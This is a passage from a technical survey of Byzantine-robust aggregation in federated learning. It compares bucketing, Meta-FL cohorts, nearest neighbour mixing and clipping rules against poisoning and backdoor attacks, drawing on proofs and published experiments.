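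They tried six defences: Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Pillutla and colleagues' approximate geometric median, norm bounding, and a defence based on differential privacy. Norm bounding clips all inputs to a common length before averaging them, and the defence based on differential privacy also adds random noise. In Meta-FL, both clip cohort aggregates, so they don't limit individual updates inside a cohort.

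Both attacks succeeded less often in Meta-FL than in ordinary federated learning under all six defences. Krum improved the most, and Aramoon and colleagues attribute this to the lower variance. The geometric median, norm bounding and the noise-based defence still failed to stop backdoors, especially under model replacement. With 15 cohorts, raising the cohort size from 5 to 10 and then to 15 further improved Krum, the median and the trimmed mean.

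### What the comparison held equal

For these robustness tests, Aramoon and colleagues gave the server the same number of inputs in both systems and made the same number of them adversarial. The share of malicious clients can still differ greatly between the two. If three of 15 inputs are adversarial in ordinary federated learning, three of 15 clients are malicious, or 20%. In Meta-FL with cohorts of five, the 15 inputs come from 75 clients, and three malicious clients, or 4%, are enough to contaminate three cohorts.

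The next table shows this comparison and two others, in which the same 75 clients take part with and without grouping. The figures for contaminated cohorts in the last two rows are expected values under random assignment.

| What is the same in both systems | Bad inputs without grouping | Bad inputs with cohorts of five |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs and bad inputs | 3 of 15 (20% of clients malicious) | 3 of 15 (4% of clients malicious) |
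| 75 clients, 3 malicious | 3 of 75 (4%) | 2.8 of 15 (19%) |
| 75 clients, 15 malicious | 15 of 75 (20%) | 10.3 of 15 (68%) |

Aramoon and colleagues found that a contaminated aggregate does less harm than a single malicious update when the server receives the same number of each. This is plausible, since four of the five members behind such an aggregate may be honest. Their results don't show that grouping a given set of clients makes the server safer. To show that, the experiment would have to match one of the lower rows, where grouping raises the share of bad inputs from 4% to 19%, or from 20% to a clear majority.

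The same problem affects the test of larger cohorts. With 15 cohorts and three attackers, going from five to 15 clients per cohort adds 150 honest clients and no malicious ones. The malicious fraction drops from 4% to 1.3%, so the improvement may come from the extra honest clients rather than from the grouping.

The scaling of the attacks also makes it hard to tell which system the comparison favoured. Aramoon and colleagues set the scaling factor equal to the cohort size, and their notation treats an ordinary round as a single cohort. A lone attacker among 15 ungrouped clients therefore multiplied its update by 15, enough to overpower the whole round. In a cohort of five it multiplied by five, enough to overpower its own cohort but not the other 14 aggregates. Several attackers in a round split the factor evenly. That makes sense if their updates all enter one average, but attackers in three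 different cohorts each need the full factor. A larger factor makes an update more damaging to a plain average but easier for Krum or a median to reject.

Even the set-up is uncertain. The main text compares 15 cohorts of five with an ordinary round of five clients, although it also claims that the two have equal numbers of inputs. The appendix gives 15 cohorts of ten and an ordinary round of 15. The 15-client baseline is more likely to be right, because Aramoon and colleagues set Krum to tolerate six attackers, which requires at least 15 inputs. The cohort size remains unclear. If it was ten, the three attackers would be only 2% of the clients.

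The accuracy comparison used a different standard, with the same number of clients taking part in each system. Every aggregation rule trained a more accurate model in Meta-FL, and Krum, which often reduces accuracy substantially, came close to the others. Krum outputs only one of its inputs, so it probably benefited from each input being an average of several clients' updates.

Meta-FL is still useful under secure aggregation, where the server can't see the 75 updates individually. Without grouping, the server would see only one sum over all 75, which a single attacker can set to anything. Fifteen aggregates with three bad ones are clearly better than that, and designs such as *CQSA* still group clients this way, in clusters of four or five that the server reshuffles every round.

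### Tests with the same clients in both systems

Two papers from 2025 kept the fraction of malicious clients the same and changed only whether the server grouped the updates. In both, the server could see individual updates and formed the groups itself.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* compares three defences with and without bucketing, in which the server averages random pairs of updates before applying the defence. The defences were the approximate geometric median, centred clipping, which limits how far each input may lie from a reference point, and Bulyan, which combines Krum with a median. The experiments used 200 clients, of whom 10% to 40% were malicious. On handwritten digits, the geometric median and centred clipping got markedly worse as the malicious fraction rose, with or without bucketing, and some versions failed to converge. In one test,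 half of the attackers reversed their gradients in an early round and the other half sent noisy parameters a few rounds later. With or without bucketing, centred clipping failed to converge, and the geometric median lost more than 31% of its accuracy as the data became more heterogeneous.

Pairing alone can't explain these failures, since the ungrouped versions failed too. But pairing is unlikely to have helped at the highest shares of malicious clients. When 30% of clients are malicious, random pairing contaminates an average of 51% of the inputs the server sees, and when 40% are malicious, the average rises to 64%.

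Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, tested lower fractions with smaller groups of clients. They used 17 clients, four robust rules and five attacks, none of which was a backdoor. A formula set the bucket size from the known number of attackers. With two attackers, each bucket held four clients, and with four attackers, each held two. With six or eight attackers, the bucket size was one, so the server did no grouping.

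The table gives their results for four attackers, or 24% of the clients. Each figure is the accuracy in percent, averaged over training and over all rules and attacks.

| Dataset | Similar data, single updates | Similar data, pairs | Very different data, single updates | Very different data, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 92.9 | 92.8 | 84.6 | 89.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 74.0 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 67.4 |
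| Purchase100 (shopping records) | 65.3 | 64.6 | 44.4 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60.4 | 61.6 | 36.7 | 37.5 |

Pairing made little difference when clients had similar data, and on two of the four datasets it slightly lowered accuracy. When their data differed strongly, it raised accuracy by five to seven percentage points on three datasets. The gain on CIFAR-10 was under one point, far less than the variation between runs. Under the most damaging attack for each method, with very different data, pairing raised accuracy from 71% to 85% on MNIST and from 45% to 59% on Fashion-MNIST, but by only 1.5 points on Purchase100 and 0.3 points on CIFAR-10.

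With two attackers and buckets of four, Erbani and colleagues found the same pattern with smaller differences. Grouping lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 points on all four datasets when clients' data were similar, and raised it by 0.9 to 3.1 points on all four when the data were very different. Grouping can therefore help even when it adds no honest clients, but in these tests the benefit depended on how much the honest clients differed.

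## Why average updates into groups before applying a robust rule?

A server that can inspect every update loses information when it averages them in groups, and the share of contaminated inputs can rise by a factor of up to $m$. But the honest inputs lie closer together, because averaging cancels some of the random noise in each client's update and mixes the updates of clients whose data differ.

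### Byzantine gradient descent

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, grouped clients to reduce noise. They were concerned that a phone may hold too little data to estimate a large model accurately, making its gradient very noisy. They assumed that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, so honest gradients differ only by chance.

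Byzantine gradient descent applies the median-of-means to training. Before training, the server divides the $n$ clients into $g$ fixed batches of $m$. In each round, it averages the gradients within each batch, takes the geometric median of the $g$ averages, and uses the result to take a gradient descent step. With a single batch, this is plain averaging, and with one client per batch, it is the geometric median of the individual gradients.

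The number of batches has to satisfy

$$2(1+\epsilon) f \le g \le n,$$

where $\epsilon$ is any small positive constant. In other words, there must be slightly more than two batches for every malicious client. The attacker may take over a different set of $f$ clients in each round. A few clean batches may also have poor averages by bad luck, so the proof requires the contaminated and the unlucky batches together to make up less than half.

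After enough rounds, the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,g}{N}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $N$ is the number of data points held by all clients together. Each batch average rests on $N/g$ data points, so more batches mean noisier averages. With the smallest permitted $g$, about $2f$, the bound becomes $\sqrt{df/N}$. The best possible error with all the data in one place and no attackers is of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, so protection costs a factor of at most about $\sqrt f$.

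Take 100 clients, five of them malicious. Going from single gradients to 20 batches of five divides $\sqrt{dg/N}$ by $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. The bound also contains a constant that moves the other way. If at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the inputs lies within a distance $r$ of the true value, the geometric median lies within $C_\alpha r$ of it, where

$$C_\alpha = \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}.$$

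This factor is 3 when a quarter of the inputs are bad and 11 when 45% are, so a server that uses as few batches as the condition allows gets a larger factor. Chen, Su and Xu add that the trade-off between tolerance and accuracy may come from their proof rather than from the problem.

The method converges quickly. For linear regression, their bound on the initial error halves about every ten rounds, until the noise term dominates.

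*Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) applies the median-of-means to reinforcement learning, where many agents jointly estimate the value of each action in each situation. As long as $f < g/2$, most groups are clean, so the output stays within the range of the honest values.

A bounded output can still be inaccurate. For an accuracy guarantee that fails with probability at most $p$, they use

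$$g = \Big\lceil 8f + \tfrac{256}{7}\ln\tfrac{2}{p} \Big\rceil$$

groups. With 1,000 agents, ten of them malicious, and $p = 1\%$, that is 274 groups of three, although 21 groups would be enough to keep the output bounded. The proof also needs groups of at least two, which is impossible under this formula once a sixteenth of the agents are malicious. In their simulations 10% were malicious and the method still worked, but each attacker simply added 10,000 to its values, and a median rejects that easily.

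### No typical client

If clients have different data, honest updates no longer scatter around a common centre. In the earlier example with the values +1 and −1, suppose 11 clients hold +1 and 10 hold −1. The average is about 0.05, but the median is +1. No client is representative of the group, so any rule that picks a typical client will ignore many of the others.

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that computing each gradient on more data doesn't solve this. Larger samples bring clients' gradients closer together when all clients draw on the same distribution. But if one client has only pictures of the digit 3 and another has only pictures of the digit 7, larger samples make each client's gradient more precise while the two remain far apart.

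An attacker can exploit this without sending anything unusual. In the "mimic" attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed, all malicious clients choose one honest client and send copies of its update. In the example, two attackers who copy a client with −1 turn a majority of 11 to 10 for +1 into a majority of 12 to 11 for −1. The median jumps from +1 to −1, while the average only moves from 0.05 to −0.04. The server can't filter out the copies by their values, since an honest client did send that update. (Exact duplicates might look suspicious, but attackers could add a little noise.)

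The attackers watch the honest updates for roughly one pass through the training data and find the direction in which these updates vary most. Then they copy a client whose updates lie far out in that direction.

The attack is especially effective against Krum, which selects inputs with close neighbours. With five attackers, the copied update has five neighbours at a distance of zero, which lowers its score and makes Krum more likely to select it.

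In a test with 25 clients, five of them malicious, the attack did little harm when the clients had similar data. Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median all reached between 90% and 93% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 93.2% for plain averaging. When each honest client had images of only one or two digits, the server would have done better against this attack with no defence. Plain averaging still reached 92.7%, but the geometric median fell to 78.9%, the coordinate-wise median to 64.3% and Krum to 37.3%.

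### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing to fix this. In every round, the server shuffles the updates, averages them in buckets of $m$ and applies a robust rule to the averages. If $m$ does not divide $n$, the last bucket is smaller.

In the example, bucketing the 21 clients in pairs gives ten pairs and one client left over. About half of the pairs hold one +1 and one −1, so they average 0. The median of the 11 averages is 0 in more than 99.9% of shuffles, close to the true average of 0.05.

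Byzantine gradient descent keeps its batches fixed, whereas bucketing draws new ones each round. This matters when clients hold different kinds of data. A fixed batch of clients with unusual data would have an unusual average in every round, and a median could ignore it throughout training. Bucketing mixes those clients with different ones each round.

The paper's first lemma describes what bucketing does to the inputs. Let $\rho^2$ be an upper bound on the expected squared distance between any two honest updates, and let $\delta$ be the malicious fraction of clients. Then:

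- At least a fraction $1-\delta m$ of the buckets is clean.
- The expected average of a clean bucket equals the average of all honest updates.
- The expected squared distance between the averages of two clean buckets is at most $\rho^2/m$.

The bound on clean buckets comes from the earlier worst-case count, where each attacker is in a separate bucket. The expected average follows from the shuffle, because each member of a clean bucket is equally likely to be any of the honest clients.

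For the distance, pair off the members of two clean buckets. The difference between the bucket averages is then the average of $m$ differences between honest updates. Because the clients are in random order, the products of different pairs' differences have an expected value of zero. Only the $m$ squared terms remain, and the expected squared distance is at most

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\cdot m\,\rho^2 = \frac{\rho^2}{m}.$$

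Bucketing divides the squared spread of the honest inputs by $m$ and multiplies the malicious share by up to $m$. The reduction in spread holds on average over shuffles but can fail in a given round. Allouah and colleagues later addressed this weakness with nearest neighbour mixing.

An earlier version of the method, called resampling, made $m$ copies of each update and distributed them over $n$ buckets. Training converged at almost the same rate, but the robust rule had to process $m$ times as many inputs.

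### Why the error becomes proportional to the malicious fraction

A good rule should have an expected squared error of at most $c\,\delta\rho^2$, for some constant $c$. With no attackers, such a rule returns the exact average of the honest updates. Krum and the medians fail this requirement on their own, because they are far from the average in the example with +1 and −1, even without an attack. The proofs bound their squared error only by a constant times $\rho^2$, however small $\delta$ is.

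Bucketing closes this gap. Suppose a rule has an expected squared error of at most $C\rho^2$ as long as the malicious share of its inputs is no more than $\delta_{\max}$. After bucketing, the honest inputs have a squared spread of $\rho^2/m$, so the error is at most $C\rho^2/m$. The malicious share is at most $\delta m$, so the server can make the buckets as large as

$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{\delta_{\max}}{\delta} \right\rfloor .$$

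Leaving the rounding aside, the error is then at most

$$\frac{C\rho^2}{m} = \frac{C}{\delta_{\max}}\,\delta\rho^2 .$$

If the malicious fraction is ten times smaller, the server can use buckets ten times as large, and the error bound is ten times smaller. With no attackers, it can put every client in one bucket, which gives the plain average.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for Krum with $\delta_{\max} < 1/4$ and for both medians with $\delta_{\max} < 1/2$. The bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor equal to the number of parameters, which would make the bound useless for a large neural network. They suspect this factor comes from how they measure distance, because the coordinate-wise median often did better than Krum in their experiments. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* proves the same three results under a slightly different definition of robustness.

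The rule requires $\delta$, or at least an upper bound on it, to set the bucket size, but it does not require $\rho^2$. This is useful because the spread of honest updates changes during training, while the number of malicious clients is assumed to stay the same.

A smaller error in each round leads to a better final model. Let $G^2$ again bound the differences between honest clients' gradients, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the random noise within each client's gradients, and let $T$ be the number of rounds. The average squared length of the true gradient over training, which is zero at an optimum, is then at most of order

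$$c\,\delta G^2 + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{c\,\delta + 1/n}{T}} + \frac1T .$$

The last two terms disappear with more training, but the first does not. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $\delta G^2$ in general, because the server can't tell a malicious client from an honest one with rare data. Models large enough to fit every client's data at once are an exception. Their honest gradients all shrink to zero near the optimum, so the differences between them disappear, and training can reach the optimum if $\delta$ is small enough.

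### Bucket size when 5% of clients are malicious

For Krum, dividing a quarter by 5% gives five. The theorem requires less than a quarter of the inputs to be contaminated, and buckets of five would allow exactly a quarter, so the largest permitted size is four. For the geometric median, the division gives ten, so the largest permitted size is nine.

These sizes are poor choices, because $C$ is not really constant. It grows as the malicious share approaches the rule's limit. Writing $s = \delta m$ for the largest possible share of contaminated buckets, the steps of the proofs give the following bounds on the expected squared error:

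$$\text{Krum: } \frac{4}{\tfrac34 - 3s}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{m}, \qquad \text{geometric median: } 4\left(\frac{1-s}{1-2s}\right)^2\frac{\rho^2}{m}.$$

The paper's final constant for the geometric median is missing a square that the line before it requires, so it is smaller than the bound used here. The table evaluates both bounds for $\delta = 5\%$, as multiples of $\rho^2$.

| Bucket size ($m$) | Largest share of contaminated buckets | Krum | Geometric median |
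|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 10% | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 15% | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 25% | no bound | 1.8 |
| 9 | 45% | no bound | 13.4 |
| 10 | 50% | no bound | no bound |

At the largest permitted bucket size, Krum's bound is no better than without bucketing, and the geometric median's is three times worse. Krum's bound is lowest when about an eighth of the buckets can be contaminated, which means buckets of two or three updates. The geometric median's is lowest at about 22%, which means buckets of four or five. The error is still proportional to $\delta$ at these bucket sizes, because the sizes also grow in proportion to $1/\delta$.

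Even the best bounds in the table are weak guarantees, because they are all well above the expected squared error of a single honest update chosen at random, which is about $\rho^2/2$. The bound for the geometric median does fall lower, to about $0.35\rho^2$, at $\delta = 1\%$ with buckets of 22. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how the error scales than for how large it will be with a given number of attackers.

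Zhu, Wang and colleagues extended the theory to more elaborate rules that filter out suspicious inputs in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (2022). They proved that bucketing slightly improves the error bound even when clients have similar data, though in their tests the filters did better without bucketing.

### Experiments with pairs

Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their digit-recognition tests with random pairs. The next table gives the accuracy in percent when clients had different data. The models without an attack trained for 4,500 steps on a dataset where the most common digit was 500 times as frequent as the rarest. Those under the mimic attack trained for only 600 steps, on equally common digits, so even averaging is less accurate there.

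| Rule | No attack, single updates | No attack, pairs | Mimic attack, single updates | Mimic attack, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Pairing brought the geometric median within 1.5 percentage points of plain averaging in both tests. Krum also improved, by 16 points under attack, but only to 53%, which is still poor for recognising digits. With a fifth of the clients malicious, the theorem does not cover Krum with any bucketing. The 25 updates form 12 pairs and one single update, and the five attackers contaminate 4.6 of these 13 inputs on average, or 35%, well above Krum's limit of a quarter. For the medians, buckets of two are just within the theorem's limit.

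A further experiment recorded which of 20 clients Krum selected when a few malicious ones trained on wrong labels. Without bucketing, Krum selected a malicious update almost every time. This is probably because the malicious clients had access to the whole dataset and so sent similar updates, while each honest client had only its own digits. With buckets of two or three, Krum spread its selections much more evenly over the clients.

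Karimireddy and colleagues also compared the rules with and without pairing under five attacks, again with five malicious clients out of 25. Besides copying, the attackers reversed the sign of their gradients, trained on wrong labels, used the "A Little Is Enough" attack, or sent a small negative multiple of the honest average. Pairing improved almost every rule under every attack.

In some runs, clients also used momentum, sending a running average of their recent gradients instead of the latest one. Momentum reduces the noise within each client's updates but not the differences between clients. Against the two attacks that keep malicious updates within the spread of honest ones, momentum alone was not enough, and the rules did better when the server also paired the updates.

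An experiment on bucket size used 53 clients and centred clipping. With five attackers, larger buckets made training converge faster, but pairs were good enough. Pairs still worked as the malicious fraction rose to nearly 25%. This fits the calculation above, where moving from single updates to pairs gives most of the improvement in the bounds.

Buckets of two remain common. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which adapts the recent training algorithm Muon to settings with malicious clients, uses them in its image experiments, with the same split of 25 updates into 12 pairs and one single update. It notes that eight malicious clients could contaminate eight of the 13 inputs, so a clean majority is no longer guaranteed. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) also lists a lower breakdown point as a drawback of bucketing.

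### A rule that needs no bucketing

Centred clipping did well in the table even on single updates. The server starts from a guess $v$ of the honest average, measures how far each update $u_i$ lies from $v$, shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius $\tau$, and averages the results:

$$v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (u_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v\rVert}\Big).$$

If no update is farther than $\tau$ from $v$, the rule returns the plain average. In the example with +1 and −1, a guess of $v = 0$ and a radius of $\tau = 1$ give exactly the right answer. The rule limits each client's contribution instead of selecting a typical client, so clients with rare data keep their influence.

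According to Karimireddy and colleagues, centred clipping meets the $c\,\delta\rho^2$ standard without bucketing, but their proof covers only up to 10% malicious clients. The rule also needs a suitable radius $\tau$, which depends on the unknown spread $\rho^2$. If $\tau$ is too large, attackers have more influence, and if it is too small, the rule also shortens honest updates. In their experiments, setting $\tau = 10/(1-\beta)$ for all attacks, where $\beta$ is the momentum, usually worked, but it failed under the wrong-label attack at $\beta = 0.99$.

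They recommend centred clipping for practical use, and the geometric median with bucketing and momentum where a good radius is hard to find.

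## How much tolerance does random grouping cost in practice?

Bucketing reduces the spread of honest inputs on average over shuffles, but increases the share of adversarial inputs. Allouah and colleagues objected to both parts of this tradeoff.

### Unlucky shuffles

Allouah and colleagues first object that an average over shuffles can hide bad rounds. For any shuffle, there are honest updates whose spread bucketing doesn't reduce at all. Suppose four honest clients hold +1, four hold −1, and the server pairs them at random. If every pair is mixed, all the pair averages are 0. If every client is paired with one holding the same value, the averages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, which are as spread out as the original values. This happens in 9 of the 105 possible pairings, or about 9%. Allouah and colleagues argue that such rounds give attackers their best chance to do damage.

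The objection matters most in small systems. With ten clients of each kind, the chance that no pair is mixed falls to about one in 730, although partial failures are more common. Attackers also can't target an unlucky round if the server shuffles after receiving the updates.

Their second objection is that bucketing multiplies the malicious share by the bucket size $m$ if every attacker lands in a different bucket. In a small system, this worst case can be the usual outcome. With 17 clients, four of them malicious, and buckets of two, attackers contaminate four of the server's nine inputs in 66% of shuffles.

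### Nearest neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues proposed a different way to average updates before applying a robust rule:

1. The server measures the distance between every two updates.
2. For each update $x_i$, it finds the $n-f$ nearest updates, counting $x_i$ itself.
3. It replaces $x_i$ with the average $y_i$ of those $n-f$ updates.
4. It applies the robust rule to $y_1, \dots, y_n$.

Each update can contribute to many averages, so the server still has $n$ inputs, and only $f$ of them belong to malicious clients. Honest clients' averages may include malicious updates, but only ones that are among the nearest.

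In the nine-client example, $f = 1$ and the server replaces each update with the average of the eight updates nearest to it, counting itself. For an honest update, those are the eight honest updates, so all eight become exactly 1.0. For −53, they are −53 and the seven lowest honest values, so −53 becomes about −5.8. The median of the nine results is 1.0, the honest average.

Mixing also helps against the mimic attack. In the earlier example, 11 clients send +1, 10 send −1, and two attackers copy a client that sends −1. Without mixing, the median is −1. With mixing, the server replaces each update with an average of 21 of the 23 updates. Each +1 becomes 0.05 and each −1 becomes −0.14, so the median is −0.14, much closer to the honest average of 0.05.

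### A guarantee for every round

To compare rules, Allouah and colleagues introduced a definition that doesn't depend on averages over shuffles. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ inputs and any subset $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\big\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S \big\rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i - \bar x_S\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the inputs in $S$. The subset stands for the honest clients. The server doesn't know who they are, so the inequality has to hold for every choice. A smaller $\kappa$ means a more accurate rule, but no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. For Krum and both medians, $\kappa$ is at least 1/3 even with a single attacker among thousands of clients.

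Mixing removes this floor. The nearest neighbours of an honest update and the set of honest clients each leave out $f$ of the $n$ clients, so at most $f$ members of either set are missing from the other. The members they share cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. What remains is at most $f$ malicious updates that got in and as many honest ones that were left out. The malicious ones can't be far away, because the total squared distance from an update to its nearest neighbours is never more than its total squared distance to the honest clients. Working this through, Allouah and colleagues show that the mixed honest inputs have an average squared distance from the true honest average of at most $8f/(n-f)$ times the original variance. If a rule has coefficient $\kappa$ on its own, mixing first gives it a coefficient of at most

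$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

The error is now proportional to the malicious fraction, as with bucketing, but the bound holds in every round. It also holds for any $f$ below $n/2$, although for the rules here $\kappa$ grows without limit as $f$ approaches $n/2$.

With exact gradients, the squared length of the final gradient is at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that shrinks as $1/T$. No algorithm can guarantee less than $\tfrac14 (f/n)\,G^2$, so mixing is optimal up to a constant factor. When clients compute gradients on random samples of their data, the result holds only on average over that sampling, but mixing has no random shuffle to add further uncertainty.

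The constant factor is large, however. The table evaluates the formulas for 100 clients.

| Malicious clients | Geometric median | Geometric median with mixing | Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean with mixing | Lower limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 0.84 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 16 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 0.33 |

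Mixing improves the geometric median's bound tenfold with one attacker but makes it slightly worse with ten. Rearranging the formula shows that mixing improves the bound only if $\delta < \kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, a threshold below one ninth for every rule. Mixing never improves the bound for the trimmed mean, whose error is already proportional to $f/n$.

Mixing also has better bounds than bucketing when 5% of clients are malicious. In the earlier bucketing table, the geometric median's best bound was $1.8\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. The 2.3 in the table above corresponds to about $1.1\rho^2$. Some of that difference comes from a sharper proof, since the bound for the geometric median alone also drops, from $4.5\rho^2$ to $2.2\rho^2$.

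### Seventeen clients, four attackers

Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods by training a model to recognise handwritten digits. Four of the 17 clients were malicious, the honest clients had very different data, and all honest clients used momentum. The attackers tried five attacks:

- "A Little Is Enough", which keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones.
- "Fall of Empires", which sends a rescaled, often reversed, honest average.
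- Reversing the honest average at full strength.
- Training on wrong labels.
- The mimic attack.

For the first two, the attackers searched in every round for the strength that pushed the server's output farthest from the honest average.

The table gives each rule's accuracy in percent under the attack that damaged it most. The figures are the best accuracy reached at any point in training, averaged over five runs, so they somewhat overstate every method's accuracy. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

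| Rule | Single updates | Buckets of two | Nearest neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing had the best worst case for all four rules. The trimmed mean with mixing did best of all, although the theory predicts no improvement for that rule. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an analysis of average rather than worst-case inputs would explain this. Bucketing did better than no preparation for three of the four rules, but it lowered the geometric median's worst case by 18 points.

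The results for the geometric median under each attack show where bucketing loses.

| Attack | Single updates | Buckets of two | Nearest neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 92.0 | 39.8 | 81.3 |
| Fall of Empires | 65.6 | 44.7 | 75.3 |
| Reversed average | 57.9 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| Wrong labels | 93.9 | 96.2 | 94.2 |
| Mimic | 96.9 | 97.7 | 97.2 |

Bucketing was the best of the three methods against the last three attacks and by far the worst against the two whose strength the attackers tuned. A likely reason for the poor results is that four contaminated inputs out of nine are close to a majority. For a single parameter, four attackers who all push upwards can move the median of 17 updates to the ninth-lowest of the 13 honest values. With nine bucket averages, they can move it to the highest of the five clean ones. The formula for the geometric median gives $\kappa =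 8.3$ for four bad inputs out of 17 and 100 for four out of nine. Pairing halves the variance of the honest inputs on average, which offsets only a small part of that increase.

A second experiment used photographs from CIFAR-10 and only two attackers among the 17 clients. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, when the clients' data differed moderately, bucketing with either median ended near 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing. When the data were fairly similar, bucketing with the geometric median still barely reached 30%. Mixing did far better in both cases. When the attackers trained on wrong labels, every method worked, though bucketing was slower.

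The bucket size made this test unnecessarily hard for bucketing. Allouah and colleagues always set it to $\lfloor n/(2f) \rfloor$, which here gives buckets of four and leaves the server with five inputs, two of them usually contaminated. Buckets of two would have given it nine inputs, with at most two contaminated. Dividing $\kappa$ for the geometric median by the bucket size, to account for the smaller spread of bucket averages, gives 9.0 for buckets of four, 3.9 for pairs and 5.3 for single updates. The theory therefore predicts that pairs would help and buckets of four would hurt. Erbani and colleagues also used buckets of four with two attackers among 17 clients and found small gains when data differed strongly, but they averaged over five attacks and four rules, which can hide a collapse under a single attack or rule.

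### Twenty clients, and a fifth attacker

Four attackers among 17 clients is just within the limit for pairs. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* contains a test that goes past it. Twenty clients trained a digit classifier for 1,500 rounds. Half of the training data was spread evenly among them, and the other half was sorted by digit before being handed out, so that each client had an excess of one or two digits. The attackers sent a multiple of the honest average, a method called inner product manipulation. They scaled it so that their updates together were three times as large as the sum of all the honest ones. (The printed formula contains two minus signs that cancel, but the attack normally reverses the average.)

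With bucketing, the robust rules failed once more than four of the 20 clients (20%) were attackers. Without bucketing, the same rules tolerated at least six attackers (30%). With nearest neighbour mixing, their accuracy was still high with nine (45%).

The paper doesn't give a bucket size for this test, but its worked example uses pairs, and that size is consistent with the result. Twenty clients form ten pairs. Four attackers can contaminate at most four pairs, so a majority is always clean. Five attackers contaminate 4.5 pairs on average, which is still fewer than half, but in 52% of shuffles they all land in different pairs and contaminate half of the server's inputs. Over 1,500 rounds, this happens nearly 800 times. With six attackers, at least half of the inputs are contaminated in 87% of shuffles.

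Averaging with an honest partner doesn't weaken this attack enough to matter. With five attackers, each sends about nine times the honest average in the wrong direction, so a pair with one attacker and one typical honest client still averages about four times the honest average in that direction.

The difference between four attackers and six is specific to this attack. In the same paper, the geometric median without bucketing averaged 93% accuracy against five attackers using inner product manipulation but only 22% against five using bit-flipping, another attack based on reversed updates. So even without grouping, a rule's tolerance can be lower than 30%.

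With six attackers, mixing improved the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean as long as no more than 60% of the data was sorted by digit. Above that, accuracy fell as the sorted share grew, and the rules failed once it passed 80%. When honest clients differ more from each other, malicious updates are more likely to be among an honest client's nearest neighbours. Even large malicious updates can be, because honest gradients that point in different directions mostly cancel, so an update several times as large as their average may still be shorter than the distance between two honest clients. Bucketing failed with six attackers however the data was distributed.

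The paper proposes a new rule that needs no preparation. Centred clipping only shortens updates beyond its radius, so each attacker can still push the result a little in every round. The new rule is the same except that it ignores those updates. It estimates the radius from medians of the received values, so the operator doesn't need to know how much honest clients differ. With six attackers and half of the data sorted, its average accuracy under the worst of six attacks was 93%. The coordinate-wise median came next with 87%, while a rule that the paper proves equivalent to centred clipping fell to 10%. The new rule was also more accurate than every bucketed or mixed alternative in the tests with inner product manipulation.

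### Eight attackers among 25

Losing the clean majority doesn't always ruin training. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* pairs 25 clients, which leaves the geometric median with 13 inputs. Eight attackers contaminate 6.9 of these inputs on average, and in 70% of shuffles they contaminate seven or eight, which is a majority.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with eight attackers using inner product manipulation, the model reached 69% accuracy when clients had very different data, 87% when their data was moderately different, and 90% when it was similar. With very different data and no attackers, the model reached 88%.

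Training probably avoided collapse because the attack was milder than the one with 20 clients and because Muon fixes the size of each training step regardless of the size of the aggregate. Attackers can therefore change the step's direction but not increase its length. The lower accuracy on very different data can't be attributed to pairing alone, because replacing honest clients with attackers also changed how the training data was divided.

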